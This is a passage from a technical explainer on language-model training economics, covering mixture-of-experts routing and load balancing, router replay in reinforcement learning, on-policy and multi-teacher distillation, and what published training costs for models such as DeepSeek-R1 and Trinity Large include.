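Developers usually spread the experts over several chips, which must then exchange data in every layer. Arcee divided each layer's experts among the eight chips of a server. At two bytes per number, the list u takes up 6 kilobytes. Sending it to four experts and returning their results moves up to 49 kilobytes per layer, or 2.7 megabytes per token over 54 layers. The backward pass repeats the exchange. Arcee chose a few large experts for Trinity instead of many small ones to make training faster on its hardware. By Tian and colleagues' formula, dividing the same layers more finely,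 with G = 12, would have raised the saving from about 10 to about 15.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied this conflict at Amazon. When they counted only FLOP, sparser models were always better, up to the sparsest design in the range they had tested, with 98.5 percent of parameters inactive. They then asked how much useful arithmetic a given cluster could deliver:

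deliverable FLOP = peak FLOP × utilisation × share of time spent training

Utilisation depends on the model's design. Suppose a sparse design needs 10²³ FLOP and runs at 25 percent of the chips' peak rate, while a less sparse one needs 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and runs at 40 percent. The sparse design then takes a third longer to train, although it needs less arithmetic.

In one of Sarkar and colleagues' examples, a developer has four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Designs with more than 96 percent of their parameters inactive can't complete the planned training in that time. When each design trains on as many tokens as the servers can process, the best one is less sparse than that 96 percent limit, and its predicted loss is 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. Sarkar and colleagues checked the predictions by training models with up to 250 billion total parameters. Ranking the designs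 by hardware time instead of FLOP reversed their order. The best degree of sparsity will differ on another cluster, so a developer can't simply copy it from somebody else's model.

Sparse routing also makes it harder to keep the chips busy when serving a finished model or generating attempts with it. When a dense model generates many answers at once, they all share each fetch of the parameters from memory. In Trinity, each token needs only four of 256 experts, and different tokens need different ones. If the choices are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of n tokens needs a particular expert is 1 − (1 − 4/256)ⁿ. The chips must therefore fetch about 63 percent of the experts at every step for 64 simultaneous answers, and 98 percent for 256. Even with 256 answers, each expert processes only four tokens per step on average. An MoE model therefore needs more simultaneous answers than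 a dense one to keep the chips busy, but its stored experts leave less memory for the answers' caches.

Sirovatka and colleagues found that Trinity generated text quickly on eight H200 GPUs. They credit both the sparse experts and an attention design that limits most layers to nearby text, so it is unknown how much of the speed comes from the experts alone.

### Keeping all the experts in use

An MoE model's extra parameters are useful only if tokens reach them. Early in training, one expert may receive slightly more tokens than the others by chance. It learns faster, its output becomes more useful, and the router raises its scores. This can continue until a few experts handle nearly all the tokens and the rest have collapsed, meaning they receive almost no tokens and stop learning.

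Uneven routing also slows training. If each expert has its own chip and one expert receives three times the average number of tokens, the other chips have to wait for it, and the layer takes about three times as long as it would with equal loads. An overloaded chip may also run out of memory and stop the run before any correction takes effect, so *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* recommends starting with roughly equal loads.

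The older correction adds a penalty, or auxiliary loss, to the prediction error that training minimises. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives its usual form:

L = N Σ DᵢPᵢ

The penalty is L = N × Σ(Dᵢ × Pᵢ), where N is the number of experts, Dᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is expert i's average share of the router's probability. With four experts and equal shares, L is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1, its minimum. If one expert has 70 percent of both the tokens and the probability, and the others have 10 percent each, L is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022) traces this penalty to the Switch Transformer.

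The developer has to choose the penalty's weight. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a large weight makes the model worse because the router prioritizes balancing loads over making good predictions. A small one leaves training unstable and the hardware underused.

DeepSeek found a way to balance the loads with little or no penalty. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the program raises the bias of every expert that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of every expert that received too many, always by the same small amount. In the example with six experts, suppose expert 4's bias has risen to 0.06 and the others are at zero. Its score with the bias is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41, so the router picks it over expert 3, which scores 0.40. The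 weights still use the original scores: 0.80/1.15 = 0.70 for expert 1 and 0.35/1.15 = 0.30 for expert 4.

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every expert's load eventually stays close to the target, within 255 tokens when there are 256 experts. In practice, the routing scores keep changing as the model learns.

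Trinity's first runs used the bias method and failed. The loads looked balanced at the start, then drifted apart until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped falling. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the fixed step. An expert that is 1 percent over its target gets the same correction as one that is 200 percent over, so the bias keeps jumping back and forth across the right value. Their replacement makes the correction depend on the size of the error:

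correction = 0.0005 × tanh(2v), where v = (average load − expert's load) / average load

The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and always stays between −1 and 1. An expert that is 1 percent over its target gets a correction of −0.00001, and one that is 200 percent over gets nearly the full −0.0005. The program then averages each correction with a running record of earlier ones, which smooths out random fluctuations. This averaging is the "momentum" in the method's name, Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates (SMEBU).

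Arcee AI's *trinity large* reports that with SMEBU the experts stayed balanced and the loss showed no sudden jumps throughout the 33-day run. But Sirovatka and colleagues were short of time and introduced SMEBU together with five other changes. They switched to more precise arithmetic, increased the number of layers without experts from three to six, added the penalty for uneven use within a text, stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents, and added a term to limit the model's raw output scores. A bug initially set that last term to zero, so it cannot explain the recovery, but SMEBU or any of the other four changes could.

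The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost of the run at roughly $20 million and attributes the collapse to the old balancing method. The technical report offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. There is no evidence yet that adopting SMEBU alone would be enough to prevent a collapse.

### When the generator and the trainer choose different experts

In reinforcement learning, the rounding mismatch between the generating and training programs can also change which experts an MoE model uses for a token. If the two candidates for the last expert slot score 0.5001 and 0.5000 in the generator, a rounding difference of 0.0002 in the trainer is enough to swap them. The trainer then computes the token's probability with an expert that was not used to generate it, and may adjust that expert's parameters.

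Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the training and inference programs send the same token to different experts (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025). They used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference program, and ran the same text through the training program. About 10 percent of the routers' choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. A statistical measure of the gap between the two programs' probabilities was 0.0015, against 0.0006 for a dense Qwen3 model.

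The remedy is to record the generator's choices and replay them in the trainer. For each token, the generator saves which experts it chose in every layer, and the trainer uses those experts regardless of what its own router would have picked. The trainer still calculates the experts' weights from its own scores, so the router can keep learning. Replay reduced the gap to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and added 3.45 percent to the time per token.

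Ma and colleagues then trained a fine-tuned version of the model on mathematics for up to 180 steps, making either one or eight updates from each round of attempts. In the table, "reweighting" means correcting for the difference in probabilities without changing the routing.

| Method | Updates per round | Best average score | Collapsed at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with reweighting | 1 | 66.2 | 105 |
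| GRPO with replay | 1 | 71.8 | did not collapse |
| GRPO | 8 | 48.8 | 120 |
| GSPO | 8 | 66.8 | did not collapse |
| GRPO with replay | 8 | 68.1 | did not collapse |

Ma and colleagues used the test benchmarks to pick the best point in each run and reported the scores from that point, so a gap of one or two points means little. The collapses are better evidence. Replay also prevented a collapse in training on software tasks, where plain GRPO failed after about 90 steps, and another on a DeepSeek model. GSPO, which computes one probability ratio for a whole attempt, stayed stable without replay.

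Other developers have had mixed results. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for keeping reinforcement learning stable. That model sends each token to only one expert, so choosing a different expert replaces the routed experts' entire contribution to the layer. *Relax* (2026) tested replay in two training systems on a Qwen3 model the same size as the one Ma and colleagues used. Replay reduced the mismatch in probabilities by about 38 percent, but rewards followed the same upward curve with and without it.

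Mismatched routing therefore doesn't always ruin a run, and replay may be a precaution that some systems don't need. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system with built-in replay, adds that replay may help little in asynchronous training, where the generator and trainer differ in many other ways. One is staleness, which means the parameters have changed since the model wrote the attempt. Replay restores the old choice of experts but not their old parameters.

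## Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. This can achieve in a few thousand GPU-hours what would take reinforcement learning many times longer, but someone must already have trained the teacher.

### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form of distillation is fine-tuning a student model on the teacher's written answers. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on them. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do alone. This method needs only text, so the student's developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters.

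Text shows which tokens the teacher produced, but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. A developer who can run the teacher can instead have both models process the same text and train the student to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. The standard form of this method requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens.

If the teacher wrote the text, however, the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into. When the student later makes an early mistake that the teacher would not make, it has to continue from a point it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token, given the text before it. Because the teacher doesn't write anything, it can process the whole attempt in one pass.

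Fine-tuning on long written answers can make small models worse. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50 to 45 percent after 8,000 solutions, then rose to 66 percent after 32,000. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 14 to 11 percent and had not recovered after 220,000. Luo and colleagues found that the models quickly learned to recheck their work as R1 does, which made their answers longer before it made them more accurate. Each extra step is another chance for error, so a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete 10 steps without an error 90 percent of the time, but 60 steps only 55 percent of the time.

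### Reverse KL divergence with three words

On-policy distillation usually measures the gap between student and teacher by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in the text it is:

KL = Σ S(v) × ln[S(v) / T(v)]

S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the student is listing the primes below 20 and has written 2, 3, 5, 7. The vocabulary has only three words:

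| Next word | Student | Teacher | Student × ln(student / teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| 13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The divergence is 0.93, and nearly all of it comes from the high probability the student gives to 9. It would be zero if the two columns of probabilities were equal.

A program can estimate this divergence from the one word the student writes. The word's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, which replaces the group-based advantage in GRPO. The advantage is +0.59 for writing 11, −0.22 for 13 and −3.00 for 9. The average, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is −0.93. This is the negative of the divergence, so raising the average advantage lowers the divergence.

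"Reverse" means that the divergence is weighted by the student's probabilities, whereas forward KL is weighted by the teacher's. The choice matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 to two good continuations and 0.01 to a bad one. A student that always picks the first has a reverse divergence of 0.69, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all three has 0.91. The forward divergence is instead lower for the even spread, at 0.36, and infinite for the student that always picks the first. Reverse KL therefore favours a student that consistently produces one good continuation over one that covers everything the teacher might produce.

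When a teacher model grades a student model's own attempts, it cannot grade tokens the student never writes. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on written answers first, so that it at least sometimes writes what the teacher would.

### A grade on every token

A rule-checked reward gives at most one bit of information about an entire attempt, and only about half a bit if the model solves the problem 90% of the time. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token the student writes, so a 10,000-token attempt gets 10,000 grades. Many of these are close to zero because the student and teacher agree on most tokens, but the rest show where the student made mistakes.

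Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student model's attempt at a puzzle about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student did the arithmetic and gave a number. The teacher model gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the final wrong answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens. GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same negative advantage.

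Grading by token also removes some of the waste in reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them, while the teacher's grades still show where each went wrong. The teacher can grade unfinished attempts, so training can use shorter ones. Training can also reuse problems. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the model roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024.

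The drawback is that nothing checks whether the teacher is right. If the teacher in the three-word example gave 9 a probability of 0.90, training would push the student towards 9, even if 9 were wrong. One remedy is to restore the rule-checked reward. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi did this for its MiMo-V2.5 model by adding a weighted outcome reward to the teacher's grades, so that no single teacher limits the student's performance.

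A larger teacher isn't always better. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B to teach a model of the same size because it worked slightly better as a teacher than Qwen3-32B.

### DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning could make a small model perform as well as one fine-tuned on R1's answers. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base this way on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, then compared it with the fine-tuned Qwen model of the same size.

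| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous compute and may still not match distilled ones. It adds that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

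The first conclusion is too broad for one experiment. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained largely with reinforcement learning, scores 79.5 on AIME 2024 and 69.5 on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scores 72.6 and 49.6. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a 32-billion-parameter model past the distilled model's scores, though the report doesn't give QwQ's training compute, which may have been high. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run also started directly from a base model, without the worked examples that DeepSeek gave R1.

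### Qwen3's comparison in GPU-hours

Alibaba made a better-controlled comparison with Qwen3-8B. It fine-tuned the model on answers from larger Qwen3 models, then compared two ways of continuing its training from that same checkpoint, using only mathematics and programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
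| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours, so it would need even less to match reinforcement learning's score. The report also says that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence for this is thin, because with 64 attempts per question, the distilled model's score rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025, which is one extra question out of 30 on each test.

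Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher-written answers, which brought the model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and then raised the score to 70 percent with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It estimated that reaching 70 percent through further fine-tuning instead would need about 30 times as much compute, or nine times as much if the teacher's answers already existed.

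These factors are less solid than the scores. The compute for fine-tuning to 70 percent is extrapolated to 2 million answers. Thinking Machines Lab ran no reinforcement learning for this comparison. It took the reinforcement learning compute from Alibaba's report and judged it similar to that of the extrapolated fine-tuning. The factor of 30 also covers only the last ten points. Generating and training on the first 400,000 answers took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, seven times as much as the on-policy stage. Measured from the base model, the compute saving is a factor of about 4.4.

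Grading the student's outputs adds little time, because generating them is the slow part. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured 868 seconds per training step with one frozen 4-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Replacing that model with three frozen models, one of them twice as large, raised the time by only 20 percent.

### Several specialists, one student

A developer usually wants one model that is good at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Training on all of these at once often produces a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. Training on them in sequence can weaken the skills learned earlier.

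Multi-teacher on-policy distillation separates learning the skills from combining them. Xiaomi presented it in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and several other developers have since adopted it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples from every area.
2. It trains a separate copy for each area with reinforcement learning, using whatever reward suits that area, and then freezes these specialists.
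3. It goes back to the fine-tuned model from step 1, which becomes the student, and has it attempt problems from all the areas.
4. A program sends each attempt to the specialist for that problem's area. A software task goes to the software specialist and an algebra problem to the mathematics specialist.
5. The specialist returns its probabilities for the student's tokens, and an update reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two.

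Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the student has learned from all the specialists. Because the specialists train independently, a failed run in one area doesn't affect the others. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* adds that the method is appealing partly because separate teams can each work on their own specialist.

Ma and colleagues compared the method with the alternatives on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The combined score below averages results in mathematics, instruction following and software, on a scale where the student before training scores 0 and the specialists score 1. The last column gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs solved. The student started at 35.8% and the specialist scored 51.2%.

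| Method | Combined score | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas together | 0.882 | 48.8 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.857 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.824 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 0.775 | 47.8 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.328 | 39.6 |

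The see-saw effect is clearest in the sequential run, which kept 98 percent of the possible gain in instruction following but only 57 percent in mathematics. Mathematics scores fell while the model trained on software. The new method has only a small advantage over the joint run, which trained on everything together. The gap in software is eight bugs out of 500, and the joint run scored higher on AIME 2025, 52.7 to 51.5.

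The student learned quickly, levelling off after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each area. But these counts leave out the specialists' training. If each specialist needed as many attempts as the joint run did in its area, the whole procedure would use about a sixth more attempts than joint training.

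Adding specialist teachers increases memory use more than arithmetic. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. Only one teacher grades each attempt, so grading takes no more arithmetic than it would with a single teacher. But at two bytes per parameter, the twelve take up 6 terabytes and can't fit on the accelerators together, so the system stores them in ordinary memory and loads each one as needed.

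Sending grades can also involve a lot of data. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full set of probabilities for a 10,000-token attempt is about 3 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues therefore send only the teacher's most probable tokens. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and uses the full vocabulary to calculate the divergence more faithfully.

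*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that matching a student's attempts to specialists worked no better than using the best single specialist. Grades for instruction following varied several times as much as those for mathematics, so they dominated the student's updates. Most of the improvement that followed came from scaling down the instruction-following grades.

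The specialists also have to resemble the student. Ma and colleagues found training stable when all the teachers came from the student's own starting checkpoint, and unstable with a stronger teacher trained differently. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned well from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but poorly from medical and tool-use specialists trained by fine-tuning. Starting the student from the specialists' merged parameters helped. When the specialists stay close to the student, the simpler method of fine-tuning on their correct answers may be nearly as good. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites work in which this recovered most of the gain.

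### Who pays for the teacher

The 1,800 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B exclude the training of its teacher. Whether to include that compute depends on whether the firm trained the teacher itself. If it did, it used the compute only once, however many students the teacher trains. A firm that uses another developer's model as the teacher spends no compute on training it.

Suppose a firm wants six small models, each needing as many GPU-hours as Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning would take 6 × 17,920 = 107,520 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation would take 6 × 1,800 = 10,800. If reinforcement learning for a teacher four times as large takes four times as many GPU-hours as for one small model, the teacher would need 71,680.

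| The firm | Reinforcement learning for every model | With distillation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| borrows the teacher | 107,520 | 10,800 | 10× |
| builds the teacher as a product in its own right | 179,200 | 82,480 | 2.2× |
| builds the teacher only to make the small models | 107,520 | 82,480 | 1.3× |

If the firm in the last row needed only one small model, distillation would take 73,480 hours, about four times the 17,920 hours that reinforcement learning would take. Distillation saves compute for firms that use another developer's model as the teacher or that train many student models.

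Another Thinking Machines Lab experiment shows the same thing with two copies of the same base model. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy. The copy caught up in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. But the first model still had to be trained, so producing both took 1 to 2 percent more compute than producing the first alone. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference to reinforcement learning spending most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which is much easier to teach once it has been found.

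None of these totals includes pre-training. If Qwen3-8B was trained on all 36 trillion tokens of its developer's training text, its pre-training took 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion = 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.4 million hours on an Nvidia H100 running at 35 percent of its peak rate. The 16,120 GPU-hours that distillation saved are only about 1 percent of the GPU time a firm would need to build the student from scratch. The saving matters most to a firm that can also download the base model.

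The forms of distillation a developer can use also depend on its access to the teacher. With an open-weight model, it can use all three. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually provide text without full token probabilities, so the developer can only fine-tune on written answers, and developers disagree over doing this without permission. A firm at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to do the search itself.

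## What published training costs include and leave out

In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. Arcee's figure for Trinity Large is $20 million. The two amounts don't measure the same thing, because "training cost" can mean any of four quantities:

- the final run: the compute for the training that produced the released model
- all runs: the final run plus pilot experiments, tests of different settings, and runs that failed
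- the base model: the pre-training that a reasoning model starts from, which another company may have paid for
- the whole programme: all of the above plus salaries, data, storage, and buying or reserving the chips

### How DeepSeek arrived at $294,000

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that learned without worked examples, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company calculates the cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

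| Item | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two thirds of the total went into R1-Zero, a separate model. A Reuters report on CTV News mentions only the 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost $82,000. DeepSeek gives that duration only approximately, as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four full days would be 96 hours and cost $16,000 more.

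The total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and DeepSeek gives no hours for them. The table also has no entry for the reward models, the six distilled models or the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run that DeepSeek compared with distillation. It also excludes pay for the researchers and for the annotators who checked some of the training examples.

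### Adding the base model

R1 started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 H800 GPU hours per trillion tokens of pre-training, or 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million.

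The $294,000 in R1's own table brings the total to $5.87 million and makes up 5 percent of it. DeepSeek had to pay the rest, but a developer who downloads V3 can avoid most of it.

During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours reported for V3's post-training don't include the training of that R1-series model.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million, 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed a lower price for computing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours for training Apertus, an unrelated open dense model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that is 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per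 GPU-hour, compared with 1.23 × 10¹⁸ for V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have had to work only slightly faster than those used for Apertus.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total, and that V3 performs as well or better. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Since both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, V3's sparse routing alone could account for nearly all of the difference in hours.

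### Experiments and discarded runs

DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million training cost for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It does not estimate their cost.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters). Each trial used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so choosing this one setting took 36,864 GPU-hours, a quarter of the total in R1's table. A similar search in the next stage should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

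Ettinger and colleagues object to estimating a model's cost by multiplying its GPU-hours by a market rate. They instead report the time that passed from start to finish, which gives $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter model at $2 per H100-hour. This figure includes the cost of waiting and repeated runs as well as productive work. It leaves out most of the research, because the team was largely applying a recipe it had already worked out.

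US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100 chips, which US rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters more for the cost of the whole programme than for the published $294,000 figure, because a company with many more chips could have run many more experiments.

DeepSeek's total spending on compute could be several times the published figure. The published GPU-hours for V3 and R1 would occupy a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek used for V3, for 60 days. If DeepSeek had that cluster for a year and spent the other ten months on experiments, its compute would cost $36 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, six times the published total. This estimate excludes salaries, and a larger stock of chips would raise it in proportion.

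Comparisons with American companies often mix the four quantities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to the Reuters report. He seems to have meant base models, so the nearest DeepSeek figure is $5.576 million, not $294,000. The comparison is still loose because OpenAI has not published what its figure covers.

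### Later disclosures

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full reinforcement learning run was completed within three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about $0.53 million. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a smaller run on a model the company had downloaded. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, the US company Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, a mixture-of-experts model. In the table below, the hours for M1, Trinity and Beam are the number of chips multiplied by the duration.

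| Model | Chips | Duration | GPU-hours | Scope of the GPU-hours | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | about 57 days | 2.79 million | Pre-training and short later stages | $5.576 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800 | 198 + 80 hours | 147,000 | R1-Zero, R1 and fine-tuning data | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800 | up to 3 weeks | up to 258,000 | Reinforcement learning | $0.53 million |
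| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300 | 33 days | 1.62 million | Pre-training | $20 million for the whole programme |
| DaisyRose-27B | 144 H200 | 18 days | 63,000 | Reinforcement learning | none |
| Beam | about 10,500 GB300 | 4 weeks | about 7.1 million | Reinforcement learning | none |

All of these figures come from the developers, and only R1's went through peer review. DeepSeek added R1's cost to the supplement of the version that *Nature* published. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details and describe the model in less human terms. Peer review makes the $294,000 figure easier to check, but it isn't an audit. Reviewers can check that hours and prices add up, but they don't normally inspect a company's computer logs or bills.

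M1's published training cost of half a million dollars leaves out most of the model's training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training, done on an existing MiniMax model before the reinforcement learning. Training 46 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3 on the same type of chip, this would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million, more than six times the published figure.

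### What Trinity's $20 million paid for

The Decoder gives a cost of $20 million for Trinity's 33-day training run, which used 1.62 million GPU-hours. That works out to $12.33 per GPU-hour, six times what DeepSeek assumed for an H800. The B300 is a newer and more expensive chip, but the range of expenses included in the $20 million better explains the difference. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee says the money covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months.

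Two of those models were Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, which Arcee trained on 512 chips each, for a little over 30 days and about 45 days respectively. Together that is roughly 920,000 GPU-hours, or $1.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. If a B300 cost $5 an hour, the Trinity Large run would cost $8.1 million, leaving about $10 million of the total for everything else. Any B300 price below about $11 an hour would leave some money over, so the total is compatible with the GPU-hours but isn't enough to work out what the run cost.

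The rest of the money had to pay for many things, including the failed early runs. Sirovatka and colleagues also used the smaller models to test the data, design and software before the main run. More than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens came from other AI models, and generating them also takes compute.

The $20 million figure probably leaves out some of the reasoning training. Arcee published it with a preview version, when the company still planned another month of reinforcement learning. The Decoder applies the figure to the reasoning model released later.

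Trinity also shows that GPU-hours on different chips are hard to compare. Its pre-training took 40 percent as much arithmetic as V3's but 61 percent as many GPU-hours, even though it ran on newer hardware. Trinity's sparsity may be part of the reason, and the newly released B300s kept producing errors. The price per GPU-hour is therefore a poor guide to the price of the arithmetic.

### Cheaper attempts and larger runs

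R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts cost about four cents each at DeepSeek's rental price. Later methods should have made the run cheaper to repeat, but some developers have instead trained on more attempts, longer ones, or both.

MiniMax-M1 used up to two and a half times as many H800-hours as R1-Zero. Its attention design reduced the compute needed to process long texts. MiniMax trained two versions, one with attempts of up to 40,000 tokens and the other with attempts of up to 80,000. The version with the higher limit did better on difficult mathematics and programming, so MiniMax had a reason to use the saved compute for longer attempts.

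Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in Beam's training run, about 19 times as many as in R1-Zero's. At R1-Zero's average of 69 seconds of chip time per attempt, 100 million attempts would have taken 1.9 million GPU-hours. Beam's took up to 7.1 million GPU-hours, or 254 seconds per attempt, on much newer chips. Many of the attempts were programming and agent tasks in which Beam had to run commands in a sandbox. Reflection used about 1.3 billion sandboxes for training and grading, and GPU-hours don't include the ordinary processors that sandboxes normally run on.

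Reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pre-training. R1's reinforcement learning runs and data took 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's whole training. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Beam has 23 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as V3. If each of Reflection's chips did as much arithmetic per hour as Arcee's, Beam's pre-training took about 4 million GPU-hours, and its reinforcement learning took nearly twice that.

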